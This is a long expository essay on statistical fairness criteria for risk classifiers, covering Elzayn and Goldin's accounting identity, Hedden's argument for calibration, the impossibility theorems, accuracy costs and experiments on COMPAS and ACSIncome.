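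**Accuracy in the identity means the Brier score.** A classifier can make a larger share of correct decisions than another and still have a worse Brier score. In the invented population, suppose one classifier flags 40 people, 32 of them correctly, and another flags 105, 63 of them correctly. The first is right in 71% of its decisions and the second in 69.5%, but their derived scores have Brier scores of 0.204 and 0.202, so the first has the larger net total. Elzayn and Goldin mention that the two measures can diverge. The differences are small, but a reported fall of a point or two in the share of correct decisions is not enough to establish that the net total rose.

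Group thresholds do not change anyone's risk score, so the total for the score stays the same, but the total for the decisions can change a lot. If the threshold in the example stays at 0.5 for Group A and drops to 0.1 for Group B, the classifier flags everyone in Group B. The total for the score is still 0.0298, while the total for the decisions is 0.0423. The total for the decisions is the sum of a miscalibration of +0.0800 and an imbalance of −0.0377, which is negative because the error-rate gaps have reversed. The gross total is 0.1177. An audit of the score alone would miss the change in the decisions.

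**There are two groups.** The proof depends on group membership being a single yes-or-no variable, and Elzayn and Goldin leave several groups, or combinations such as race and sex, to later work. One could compare each group with everyone else, but the net totals would then add up to zero, because if one group makes up a larger share of the people with the outcome than of the people without it, the other groups together must make up a smaller share.

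### Outcomes that are not yes or no

For outcomes such as income or the length of a hospital stay, Elzayn and Goldin prove a more general identity. The net total equals the covariance, across levels of the outcome, between Group A's share of the people at each level and the average prediction error there. The total is large when one group is concentrated where the model predicts too low and the other where it predicts too high. Improving accuracy does not always reduce the total and can raise it. For example, removing random scatter from the predictions for people with the same outcome lowers the mean squared error but leaves the total unchanged.

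The total can also be zero for an imperfect model, even if the groups have different average outcomes. In Elzayn and Goldin's counterexample, the outcome is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether a person's outcome is in the upper half. The model predicts 0.75 for people in the upper half and 0.25 for everyone else. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, so its average outcome is 0.70, compared with 0.30 for the other group.

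The predictions are calibrated within groups because group membership adds no information once we know which half a person is in. They are balanced because two people with the same outcome are in the same half and get the same prediction. But the model is far from perfect, since it makes the same prediction for someone at 0.51 and someone at 0.99. In each half, it predicts too high for some people and too low for others, but these errors are unrelated to group.

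The conflict returns if an organisation records only whether each person's outcome was above 0.75. The model's information now supports a score of 0 for the lower half and 0.5 for the upper half. The Brier score is 0.125, the bracket is 0.533 and total unfairness is 0.067, all of it imbalance. People who reached 0.7 and 0.1 now both count as a "no", but the first person has a higher score and is much more likely to belong to the group with the higher outcomes. Part of the unfairness in a yes-or-no task may therefore come from recording the outcome as yes or no.

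The counterexample depends on an unusual arrangement, in which group shares jump at exactly the point where the model's information changes. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility holds if a group's share only rises or only falls as the outcome increases, and if the average prediction never changes by more than the outcome does. The example breaks the second condition, because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the outcome crosses 0.5. Models that shrink their predictions toward the average will often satisfy that condition. Even when the conditions fail, total unfairness cannot exceed the root mean squared error times the standard deviation of the group's share across outcome levels. In the example this limit is 0.058, and the actual total is zero.

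### Do the weights mean anything morally?

The weights come from the covariance formula rather than from a judgment about how much each violation harms people, and in some cases they match that harm poorly.

A gap that affects a small group gets little weight in the total. Suppose Group B in the invented population had 2 people for every 100 in Group A, with the same mix of scores and outcomes. Each person in Group B would face the same odds as before, but the net total would fall from 0.0298 to 0.0022. Elzayn and Goldin note that violations where the groups barely overlap use little of the budget. This weighting is correct for measuring prediction error but strange for measuring unfairness, since minorities are often the people whom fairness criteria are meant to protect.

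The factor PPV − FOR causes another problem, because it gives less weight to error-rate gaps when the classifier is uninformative. If an agency ignored the scores and flagged 90% of Group A and 10% of Group B by lottery, the gaps in true and false positive rates would both be 80 points, compared with 30 and 14 for the original classifier. Yet the weighted imbalance would be 0.0278, slightly less than the original's 0.0298. The lottery's net total would be higher, at 0.0440, only because its worse predictions add miscalibration.

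The weights also determine how much one kind of unfairness counts relative to another, and people might reject those ratios. For the original classifier, a one-point gap in FOR counts about 2.6 times as much as a one-point gap in true positive rates, whether a flag leads to treatment or to detention. Someone who cares only about error rates would say that the equalised-odds correction reduced unfairness from 0.0298 to zero, while someone who cares only about what a flag indicates would say that it increased unfairness from zero to 0.0365. The identity is compatible with both views. Elzayn and Goldin call it "descriptive rather than normative" and say that it does not determine which allocation of unfairness is right.

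### Hedden's argument for calibration

We would not need a combined total if fairness required only one of these criteria. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that only calibration within groups could be a requirement. He describes an obviously fair algorithm and checks which criteria it violates, because a criterion that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate is not necessary for fairness.

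In his example, each person gets a biased coin at random, labeled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The algorithm predicts whether each person's coin will land heads, using the number on the label as the risk score. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75, of which 9 land heads, and 8 have coins labeled 0.125, of which 1 lands heads. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 0.6, of which 6 land heads, and 10 have coins labeled 0.4, of which 4 land heads. The base rate is therefore 50% in both rooms. The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and the PPV is 75% in A and 60% in B. People whose coins land heads have an average score of 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B. Hedden lists eleven statistical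 criteria, and this algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups, which it cannot violate.

The net total for these scores is zero because the base rates are equal. The average score is 0.1675 higher in room A among people who get heads and 0.1675 lower among people who get tails, so the two gaps cancel. The gross total is 0.042, higher than the corrected invented classifier's 0.0365. If Hedden is right that nobody in the rooms has a complaint, a high gross total is not always a sign of unfairness either. His argument is also a problem for the identity's version for decisions, because the miscalibration in that version consists of gaps in PPV and FOR, and equal PPV is one of the criteria he rejects.

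Hedden qualifies his conclusion by saying that race and sex, unlike rooms, shape people's lives and have been the basis of oppression. He accepts that violating the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness, and that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. He also does not prove that calibration is required. His example does not rule it out, and he finds it intuitive that a score should have the same evidential value for everyone.

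Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reaches a similar view by criticising the complaint that a group's higher false positive rate exposes its members to a higher risk of error. In the invented population, Group A's false positive rate is 20%, but no individual without the outcome has a 20% chance of being wrongly flagged, because the classifier always flags the 10 with a score of 0.8 and never flags the 40 with a score of 0.2. The rate reflects how scores are spread in the group.

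### Replies in defence of error-rate balance

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden's example is the wrong kind of prediction. One can find a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but one can't release the same defendant repeatedly to find their chance of reoffending, so COMPAS and nearly all other risk tools rely on what similar people did. The paper compares a car insurer that sets a price from a customer's own driving record with one that uses the records of other people of the same age and sex, and so charges the customer for what others did. Several philosophers hold that this fails to treat a person as an individual and is wrong unless something outweighs it.

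Viganò and colleagues argue that such predictions need a justification, which will usually be their overall benefit. This benefit plausibly justifies them only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, which equalised odds could ensure. Equalised odds might therefore be necessary for predictions about people, even though it is unnecessary for predictions about coins.

The distinction is a good one, but it is not enough to justify requiring equal error rates. Viganò and colleagues say they do not know which criterion would make the harm proportionate. Hedden also has a version of his example without coins. In it, predictions about real behavior, such as defaulting on a loan, give each person's correct probability, and people are sent to the two rooms at random. The error rates can still differ between the rooms. Viganò and colleagues would have to say either that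 people in one room now have a complaint, which is hard to believe, or that predictions based on other people's data could never be that good. The second answer seems more promising to me, since a real score averages over people who differ in ways the model does not record.

 

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) challenges the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated by race may not be calibrated by age, neighborhood or a combination of these. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. For example, the 40 people the invented model gets wrong are also a group, and in that group nobody with a score of 0.8 has the outcome and everybody with a score of 0.2 does. Calibration between Groups A and B therefore does not establish what a score of 0.8 indicates about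 a particular member of Group A. Hu applies the same objection to other group criteria, so it weakens Hedden's case for calibration without strengthening the case for equal error rates.

The chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects calibration as a requirement on different grounds. It argues that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring is unfair bias, and that there is no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. It allows in principle for interventions that correct unequal false positive rates.

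Other defenses start from the history of real groups, which Hedden's rooms leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an argument about "evidentiary unfairness". Living in a poor neighborhood predicts default, so a poor person who would repay has trouble showing it, and a calibrated score can rate that person high-risk. The encyclopedia also reports Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably burdening others. That view supports better predictions for the group more directly than it supports equalising error rates by lottery, which made the invented classifier less accurate for both groups.

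Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, offer a principle that could support either side. People who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects, whatever their group. According to a poster on the theory, *Fair equality of chances*, the principle leads to equalised odds if the true outcome justifies the inequality, and to equal predictive values if the decision does. A defendant who will not reoffend can invoke the first version. The second suits cases where the decision itself gives people a claim to equal prospects afterwards, but it is harder to find a defendant who would invoke it.

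## Proofs about which criteria can be met and what accuracy they cost

Two papers from 2016 proved that one classifier can almost never satisfy both calibration and equal error rates when base rates differ between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues worked with risk scores, and Chouldechova worked with decisions.

### Two impossibility theorems

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a score is calibrated within each of two groups, people with the same outcome can have the same average score in both groups only if the groups' base rates are equal or the score is perfect. A perfect score is 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone else.

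Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, gave a short proof. The average of a calibrated score in a group equals the group's base rate. So whatever the score lacks among people with the outcome, it must have in excess among people without it. In Group A of the invented population, the 50 people with the outcome average 0.68, so their scores fall short by 0.32 on average and by 16 in total. The 50 people without the outcome average 0.32, an excess of 16 in total. In Group B, 32 people fall short by 0.50 on average and 68 people have an average excess of 0.235, and both totals happen to be 16 again. For any calibrated score,

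base rate × average shortfall = (1 − base rate) × average excess

In Group A, the excess therefore equals the shortfall, while in Group B it is 0.47 times the shortfall. Because the base rates differ, these ratios differ too, so the two groups can have the same shortfall and the same excess only if both numbers are zero and the score is perfect.

Chouldechova's result for decisions follows from a formula that links four quantities within any group:

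FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here p is the base rate. The formula restates the definition of PPV. True positives make up p × TPR of the group, false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR, and PPV determines the ratio between them. For the original invented classifier, PPV is 80% in both groups, so the middle factor is 0.25. Group A's false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and Group B's is 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.9%. A classifier with equal PPVs and equal true positive rates in both groups would have a false positive rate 2.1 times as high in Group A as in Group B, unless neither group had any false positives.

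An imperfect test can fall under that exception. If it flags half the people with the outcome in each group and nobody else, both groups have a PPV of 100%, a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of zero. But their false omission rates still differ, at 33% in Group A and 19% in Group B.

Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria too. A calibrated score averages 0.50 in Group A and 0.32 in Group B, so the two groups cannot have the same distribution of scores. Smola and Smola (2026) prove this in *The Pokémon Theorem*, and also prove that a score can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds only if it carries no information about the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* has an example of such a rule, in which a bank shortlists 30% of the mortgage applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in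 both groups.

The theorem in Smola and Smola's title is broader. If the data of two groups differ, then whatever finite list of criteria a model satisfies, it still treats the groups differently on some other comparison. They add that this comparison may not matter for the decision, so the theorem is better read as a warning against relying on a checklist than as proof that every model is unfair.

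### How large the violations must be

No real score meets the conditions exactly, so an organisation needs to know how close it can get. Kleinberg and colleagues already had an approximate version of their theorem. Smola and Smola derive a simpler one, which holds for any score between 0 and 1:

base-rate gap × mean prediction error ≤ calibration gap + weighted gaps in average score

The mean prediction error is the average distance between score and outcome in one of the groups. The calibration gap compares how far each group's average score is from its base rate. The remaining term is a weighted sum of two absolute gaps between the groups' average scores, one among people with the outcome and one among people without it. The weights are the other group's shares of people with and without the outcome.

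In the invented population, the left side is 0.18 × 0.32 = 0.058. The calibration gap is zero, and with the error measured in Group A, the weighted gaps add up to 0.32 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.085 = 0.115, so the violations are about twice as large as they have to be.

This inequality avoids two limitations of Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity. It uses absolute values, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel, and it does not require a globally calibrated score. For the reweighed scores, the identity's weighted sum was near zero, but the right side of Smola and Smola's inequality is 0.169, up from 0.115 before reweighing. It rose because Group A's scores are now too low on average and Group B's too high. Like the identity's limit on the gross total, the inequality only sets a minimum, so a classifier can still become both less accurate and less unfair. The calibration gap compares only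 averages, so it would miss scores that are too high for some members of a group and too low for others.

### Keeping calibration and equalising one error rate

Pleiss and colleagues found that an organisation can equalise one measure of error across groups while keeping its score calibrated, which may be the average shortfall, the average excess or a weighted sum of the two. Equalising two different measures of this kind requires a perfect score.

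Their method leaves the worse-predicted group alone and damages the predictions for the other group. For a randomly chosen share α of that group, it replaces the person's score with the group's base rate. The score remains calibrated, because people who receive the base rate as their score have the outcome at that rate. The share is

α = (worse group's error − better group's error) / (error if everyone in the better group got the base rate − better group's error)

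Suppose a hospital wants the average shortfall among people with the outcome to be equal across groups in the invented population. It is 0.50 in Group B and 0.32 in Group A, so the method has to worsen Group A's scores. If everyone in Group A received the base rate of 0.50, the group's shortfall would be 0.50. The share of Group A's scores that must be replaced with the base rate is therefore 0.18/0.18, or 100%, and the hospital must discard everything it knows about individuals in Group A. The gap between the groups among people without the outcome then grows from 0.085 to 0.265, and the Brier score worsens from 0.160 to 0.205. Equalising the excess instead would mean discarding everything the hospital knows about individuals in Group B.

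The example is at the limit of what is possible, because if the model predicted even slightly worse for Group B, no calibrated score for Group A could be bad enough to match it. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem with COMPAS when they tried to equalise the average excess for black and white defendants who did not reoffend. To match the figure for black defendants, the scores for white defendants would have had to be worse than giving every white defendant the group's base rate.

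They also tried the method on two other datasets. On the Adult census data, they equalised the shortfall for men and women who earned more than $50,000, but the gap between men and women who earned less grew, and overall errors rose. On a heart-disease dataset of 906 people, they compared middle-aged and older adults using a weighted error that counted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm. The two groups' weighted errors were nearly equal from the start, so there was little to correct.

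Pleiss and colleagues were dissatisfied with their own method because it makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other. It also chooses at random whose predictions get worse, which they thought most practitioners would reject in medicine or criminal justice. But if the original scores are as good as the available information allows, any calibrated alternative that equalises the same measure of error between the groups makes at least as many errors. They concluded that practitioners would often do better to choose either calibration or equal error, or to collect data that improve predictions for the worse-predicted group.

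### Ways round the theorems

Each theorem compares criteria that apply to the same object in a fixed population. Researchers have avoided the limits these theorems prove by changing one of those conditions.

**Calibrated scores with balanced decisions.** Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) required the scores to be calibrated, and required equal error rates only for the decisions based on those scores. Penn and Patty (2026) write in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out exactly when such scores exist.

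The invented population has one solution of this kind. Suppose each person's score after the equalised-odds correction is the share of people with the outcome among those in the same group who received the same decision. Group A's scores are then 0.80 and 0.347, and Group B's are 0.653 and 0.20. These scores are calibrated within groups, and applying a threshold of 0.5 to both groups gives them equal error rates.

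Both theorems still hold here. The decisions have unequal PPVs, and the average scores of people with the same outcome still differ between groups. The scores also include the coin flips, so some people in Group A who originally scored 0.8 now get 0.347 by chance, and the Brier score rises from 0.160 to 0.191. The solution suits an organisation that publishes scores and acts on them with one threshold, but it is of little use to a judge who sees only the label and wants it to mean the same thing for everyone.

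**The best decisions with equal predictive values.** Benger and Ligett require decisions to have equal positive predictive value (PPV) and equal false omission rate (FOR) across groups. They assume that the scores are calibrated within groups and take a finite number of values, that the organisation knows each person's group, and that it accepts some random decisions.

For each group, the algorithm works out every pair of PPV and FOR that a decision rule could achieve. At a given selection rate, the best rule flags everyone above a cutoff and chooses at random among people exactly at it. The achievable regions differ between groups, so the algorithm finds where they overlap and picks the pair there with the lowest loss. This resembles Hardt and colleagues' search for the overlap of two ROC hulls, with predictive values in place of error rates.

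A group's PPV cannot exceed its highest score. If the highest score is 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, equalising their PPVs means neither can be above 60%, so flags in the first group must be less reliable than its scores allow. In the invented population, the original classifier already has equal predictive values, so the algorithm would leave it unchanged, along with the 30-point gap in true positive rates. Benger and Ligett also show how to find the classifier with equal predictive values that comes closest to equalised odds, and report that its performance is often close to the best possible.

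**People who respond to the rule.** The theorems take base rates as given. Penn and Patty treat the outcome as a choice, such as whether to comply with a tax rule, which people make knowing how the system will classify them. Complying costs each person something, and a favorable decision is worth r to them. A person complies if

cost of complying ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

because TPR − FPR is how much complying improves their chance of a favorable decision. The base rate is then the share of a group whose cost is below that amount, and an institution can change it by changing r.

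Penn and Patty first equalise the true and false positive rates by post-processing. They then set r, the value of a favourable decision, separately for each group so that the base rates match, which makes the predictive values equal too. In one of their examples, the cost of complying is normally distributed, with mean 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. If TPR − FPR is 0.405, as it was after the equalised-odds correction, a favourable decision has to be worth 1/0.405, or about 2.5, more to members of the second group.

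Identical decisions then have different consequences depending on a person's group. Penn and Patty prove that this is unavoidable whenever one group faces systematically higher costs. Otherwise, equal stakes can work, though they may have to discourage compliance to equalize it. Penn and Patty note that means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income already attach different consequences to the same decision. The model covers only behavior that people can still change, which excludes past crimes and medical diagnoses. A court that set different penalties by race for the same finding would also create a more obvious unfairness than the one it removed.

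### What a constraint costs in accuracy

In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) work out how much accuracy an organisation loses when it enforces either demographic parity or equal opportunity, assuming that the true probabilities are known. The impossibility theorems do not settle this question.

For demographic parity, they prove that the most accurate rule flags a person if

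P(outcome | x) − c − λ × [P(group | x) − c̄] > 0

where x is the information about the person, c is the usual threshold, and λ sets how strictly the rule enforces parity. The constant c̄ comes from the fairness measure. Features typical of the group that the classifier flags more often raise the bar for a person, and features typical of the other group lower it. If the classifier knows each person's group, the rule reduces to a separate threshold for each group.

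A fairness criterion lowers accuracy only through the people whose decisions it changes. Each changed decision adds to the expected loss in proportion to the distance between that person's probability and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, changing the decision for someone with a score of 0.8 adds 0.6 expected errors, because the decision goes from being right 80% of the time to 20%. Demographic parity in the invented population requires 30 such changes, for instance by no longer flagging 30 high scorers in Group A. That adds 18 expected errors among 200 people, so accuracy falls from 80% to 71%. If the scores had been 0.55 and 0.45, the same 30 changes would have added 3 errors, but accuracy would have started at only 55%.

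The number of decisions that must change to meet a fairness requirement depends on how closely the outcome and the protected attribute align. In one of Menon and Williamson's illustrations, each person has a value between −1 and 1. People with a value above 0 have the outcome, and people with a value above t belong to the protected group. When t is 0, the outcome and the group coincide, so a classifier cannot predict one without revealing the other. As t increases, the two match less closely, and the requirement can be tightened without losing accuracy until it is stricter than what the most accurate classifier already satisfies. After that, each further step reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

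For equalised odds, Smola and Smola prove a lower bound on the error rate:

error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − selection gap / base-rate gap)

The overall base rate is p, and the selection gap is the difference between the groups in the share flagged. The corrected classifier flags 33.8% of Group A and 26.5% of Group B, so its error rate must be at least 0.41 × (1 − 0.073/0.18) = 24.4%. Its actual error rate is 26.8%. If an agency also required equal selection rates, the error rate would be at least 41%, the same as flagging nobody.

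### When fairness makes predictions worse for both groups

Overall accuracy can fall because one group loses accuracy or because both do. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves that if two groups must have the same error rate, the overall error rate cannot be lower than the best achievable rate for the group that is harder to classify. If a hospital's best possible diagnosis is right 90% of the time for one group and 50% for the other, equal error rates mean at most 50% accuracy for both. Than's proof does not support the paper's further claim that learning from finite data makes disparity unavoidable even when a perfect rule exists. It shows that, in the worst case, the ratio of one group's error to the other's is at least a quarter (with a floor on the denominator), which is also true when the errors are equal.

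Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, work out when it can make sense to accept more errors in both groups. They call a rule more accurate if both groups' error rates are lower, and fairer if the difference between them is smaller. The accuracy-fairness frontier consists of the results that no other rule can improve on in both respects.

The shape of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends on how the available information relates to outcomes in each group. Consider the best rule for Group A and the best rule for Group B. The inputs are group-balanced if each rule has a lower error rate for its own group than for the other. This can happen when frequent changes of address are a good sign among rich borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign among poor borrowers, who move because of evictions. The inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error rate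 under both rules. This can happen when a hospital records data more accurately for its richer patients.

With group-balanced inputs, a rule that raises both groups' error rates is never on the frontier, because some other rule is at least as fair and more accurate. *Algorithm Design* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, shows that reducing accuracy for both groups in return for fairness can be justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed.

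Liang and colleagues give an example in which an organisation classifies people by a test that is either positive or negative, without using group membership. Following the test leads to errors for 25% of one group and 33.3% of the other, and the only way to narrow the gap is to use the test less. If the organisation ignores the test for a random half of the people and tosses a coin instead, the error rates rise to 37.5% and 41.7%, and the gap shrinks from 8.3 points to 4.2. The gap disappears only when the organisation ignores the test completely and is wrong about half of each group.

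If group membership is an input, the classifier can equalise error rates by raising the better-off group's from 25% to 33.3% and leaving the worse-off group's at 33.3%. Liang and colleagues prove that in such cases the worse-off group always gets its lowest achievable error rate on the frontier, so equality requires levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off while nobody gains. They also prove that removing group membership from the inputs gives a worse result by every standard they consider if the remaining inputs are group-balanced.

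Here, "justified" means only that a decision-maker with some consistent preference for accuracy and equality would choose the rule. Such preferences are not rare. In a 2007 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, 31% of participants sometimes chose a more equal division of money that left everybody with less. Most participants did not, and the theorem does not show that they were wrong.

The result also depends on which errors count. The original invented classifier is wrong about 20% of each group, so it has no unfairness by the simplest version of this measure, despite its 30-point gap in true positive rates. Liang and colleagues let the weight given to an error depend on its type and on the person's group, so their framework also covers false positive rates and equalised odds.

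### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Menon and Williamson observe that a stricter fairness requirement can never improve performance, because it only rules out some classifiers. This is true when the outcomes used to measure performance are correct. Liang and colleagues likewise assume that the algorithm learns from the same population on which they measure its errors. Blum and Stangl, and separately Wick and colleagues, object that the recorded outcomes may be wrong for one group. A fairness constraint can then correct part of the mistake and make the classifier more accurate about what really happened.

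For example, suppose two groups of 100 people are identical. In each, 50 people have strong symptoms of a disease, and 40 of them have it. The other 50 have weak symptoms, and 10 of them have it. Doctors diagnose every case in Group A but only half of the cases in Group B, whether the symptoms are strong or weak. Group B's records therefore show the disease in 20 of the 50 people with strong symptoms and 5 of the 50 with weak ones.

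A model fitted to these records gives people with strong symptoms a score of 0.8 in Group A and 0.4 in Group B. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags nobody in Group B. The most accurate way to achieve equal opportunity is to flag everyone with strong symptoms, which catches 80% of the recorded cases in each group.

| Rule | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy | True accuracy, Group A | True accuracy, Group B |
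|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 77.5% | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| Equal opportunity | 72.5% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | 67.5% | 75% | 70% | 80% |

Equal opportunity raised true accuracy by 15 points, but an organisation that looked only at its records would see a 5-point loss. The constraint worked because the doctors missed cases at the same rate among people with strong and weak symptoms, so the true positive rate in the records matched the real one. Blum and Stangl proved a result of this kind for equal opportunity, assuming that the groups' true base rates are equal.

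Equalised odds does worse because it also uses the recorded false positive rate. Of the 50 people the rule flags in Group B, 30 have no recorded disease, but 20 of those 30 are actually ill. The recorded false positive rate is therefore 40%, while the true rate is 20%, and the procedure makes Group A's decisions worse to match the recorded rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* cautions that equalised odds depends on reliable outcome data.

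An audit of total unfairness based on the records would be wrong in the same way. According to the records, equal opportunity raises the net total from 0.046 to 0.049 and the gross total from 0.063 to 0.076. When the true outcomes are used instead, it removes every gap between the groups, and the gross total falls from 0.100 to zero.

The theorems about lost accuracy still hold for the recorded outcomes, but whether the constraint actually lowers accuracy depends on facts missing from the records. If Group B really had only 25 cases, its records would look the same, and the constraint would cause 10 more wrong decisions among 200 people.

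## Experiments that measure calibration and error rates together

The theorems limit how closely a classifier can satisfy calibration and equal error rates at once, but they do not predict what a particular intervention will do on real data. Researchers can find that out only by measuring both calibration and error rates before and after the intervention, and many measure just one. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied group thresholds from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn to data on crime, income, law school, lending, health and education. The thresholds narrowed the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the groups' selection rates had been more than 20 percentage points apart, and widened it in 3 of 4 cases where they had been less than 5 points apart. Narla reported gaps in selection rates and error rates but not in predictive values,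 so readers can't tell from these results whether the thresholds removed unfairness or moved it.

### Four benchmark datasets

Elzayn and Goldin measured both kinds of violation on four datasets common in fairness research. They compared black and white defendants in COMPAS, and women and men in Adult. In German Credit, which records whether loan applicants are good credit risks, they compared people aged 25 to 60 with everyone else. In Bank Marketing, which records whether customers of a Portuguese bank opened a new account, they compared customers over 25 with the rest. The models did not receive group membership as an input, although the listed inputs for German Credit include age, which could reveal the group.

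In the first experiment, Elzayn and Goldin tested what happens when predictions improve. They started with a single input and added more in the order the dataset lists them, refitting four types of model as they went: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest (an average of many trees) and gradient boosting (trees that each correct the errors of the ones before). They recalibrated every model's scores with isotonic regression. To estimate miscalibration, they sorted people by score into 20 bins of equal size and calculated the covariance between group and outcome inside each bin.

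On all four datasets, the net total fell as the Brier score improved, and the points lay close to the line given by the identity. The split between imbalance and miscalibration changed as the models gained inputs, and sometimes one of the two changed sign.

This is a weak test of the theory, because the identity is a theorem that holds for any population, including a sample of a few thousand people. If the isotonic curve was fitted to the same people who supplied the totals, every score would equal the outcome rate among those who received it, and only binning could move a point off the line. If the totals came from new people, calibration would be approximate and a close fit would be stronger evidence. The paper does not mention separate test data.

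### Fairness methods on the same data

In their second experiment, Elzayn and Goldin compared fairness interventions. They ran Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient with five targets: demographic parity, equalised odds, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equal overall error rates. They also used reweighing, equalised-odds post-processing, calibrated equalised odds and the reject-option rule from AI Fairness 360, and fitted logistic regressions with an increasing penalty λ on imbalance.

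Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, and the net total then rose. In the penalised regressions, imbalance fell as λ increased, while miscalibration and the net total rose.

A likely reason is that the model does not use race as an input, so it can narrow the gap in scores only by relying less on inputs that differ between the races. Suppose black defendants have more prior arrests on average and the model stops using prior arrests. People with different risks then get the same score. The gap in scores narrows, but at any given score black defendants reoffend more often than white ones.

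Another version penalised imbalance only among people with the outcome, which corresponds to equal opportunity. The gap among people without the outcome also shrank on some datasets. On COMPAS, however, closing the gap among reoffenders reversed the gap among non-reoffenders.

Elzayn and Goldin present all of this in charts, with no table or numbers in the text for how much any gap or Brier score changed. The paper therefore establishes the direction in which the violations moved, but not the size of the change. The text and captions are also inconsistent about whether the main charts penalise the whole imbalance or only the part among people with the outcome.

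### Results that follow from the identity

Some of these directions were certain before the experiment. The net total is the Brier score rescaled, so it had to rise whenever the Brier score worsened. The substitution was also partly certain, because any fall in the signed imbalance must come with an equal or larger rise in the signed miscalibration unless the Brier score improves.

Calibrated equalised odds keeps miscalibration at zero, so if it worsens the Brier score, the weighted imbalance must grow. In the earlier hospital example, it raises the net total from 0.0298 to 0.0381, and all of that is imbalance among people without the outcome. Defrance and colleagues list the AI Fairness 360 version as offering no guarantee of fairness.

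The net total also has a maximum. A globally calibrated score has its worst Brier score, and so its largest net total, when it gives everyone the overall base rate. For ProPublica's COMPAS counts that maximum is 0.0289, and the labels that courts received already have a net total of 0.0263. No intervention on those labels could raise the net total by more than 10%, however much accuracy it lost. In the invented population, where the scores are more informative, the total could rise by half.

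The identity doesn't determine how much accuracy a real method loses or how the violation is divided among the gaps. On COMPAS, the division matters much more because the total violation can grow so little.

### How far the gaps move

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) contains the numbers missing from the charts. Jiang and Dobriban trained a small neural network on COMPAS and on ACSIncome, a dataset of incomes from an American census survey. They used separate data for training, post-processing and testing, and averaged their results over 50 random repetitions. ACSIncome has five groups, and each gap is the largest difference between any two of them.

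| Data and constraint | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap | PPV gap | FOR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no constraint | 68% | 27 points | 19 | 7 | 3 |
| COMPAS, equalised odds | 67% | 9 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| COMPAS, selection rates, TPR, FPR and PPV | 61% | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| ACSIncome, no constraint | 79% | 24 | 9 | 23 | 8 |
| ACSIncome, equalised odds | 78% | 6 | 6 | 33 | 14 |
| ACSIncome, selection rates, TPR, FPR and PPV | 69% | 5 | 3 | 7 | 23 |
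| ACSIncome, TPR, PPV and FOR | 57% | 11 | 57 | 11 | 11 |

The equalised-odds rows come from a post-processing method by Xian and Zhao. On COMPAS it reduced accuracy by one point and removed most of the error-rate gaps, but the PPV gap doubled and the FOR gap more than doubled. With weights calculated from ProPublica's counts, the gross total is about 0.027 before and 0.029 after, a difference within the rounding error of the published gaps. The error-rate gaps' share of that total drops from about 60% to about 15%, so the method moved unfairness from the error-rate gaps to the PPV and FOR gaps and added little or none.

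That conclusion depends on the weights, though. Without weights, the four COMPAS gaps add up to 56 points before the intervention and 35 after it. Someone who thinks a point of TPR matters as much as a point of PPV would say that the method removed more than a third of the unfairness while giving up almost nothing. On ACSIncome, the unweighted sum falls only from 64 to 59.

Jiang and Dobriban then used their own method to hold the gaps in selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV to about 5 points at once. They largely succeeded, but accuracy fell by 7 points on COMPAS and 10 on ACSIncome. The violation moved to FOR, the one measure they had left unconstrained, where the gap grew from 3 points to 15 on COMPAS and from 8 to 23 on ACSIncome. When they constrained FOR together with TPR and PPV and left FPR unconstrained, they often found no solution at 5 points and had to allow 10. The FPR gap then grew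 from 9 points to 57.

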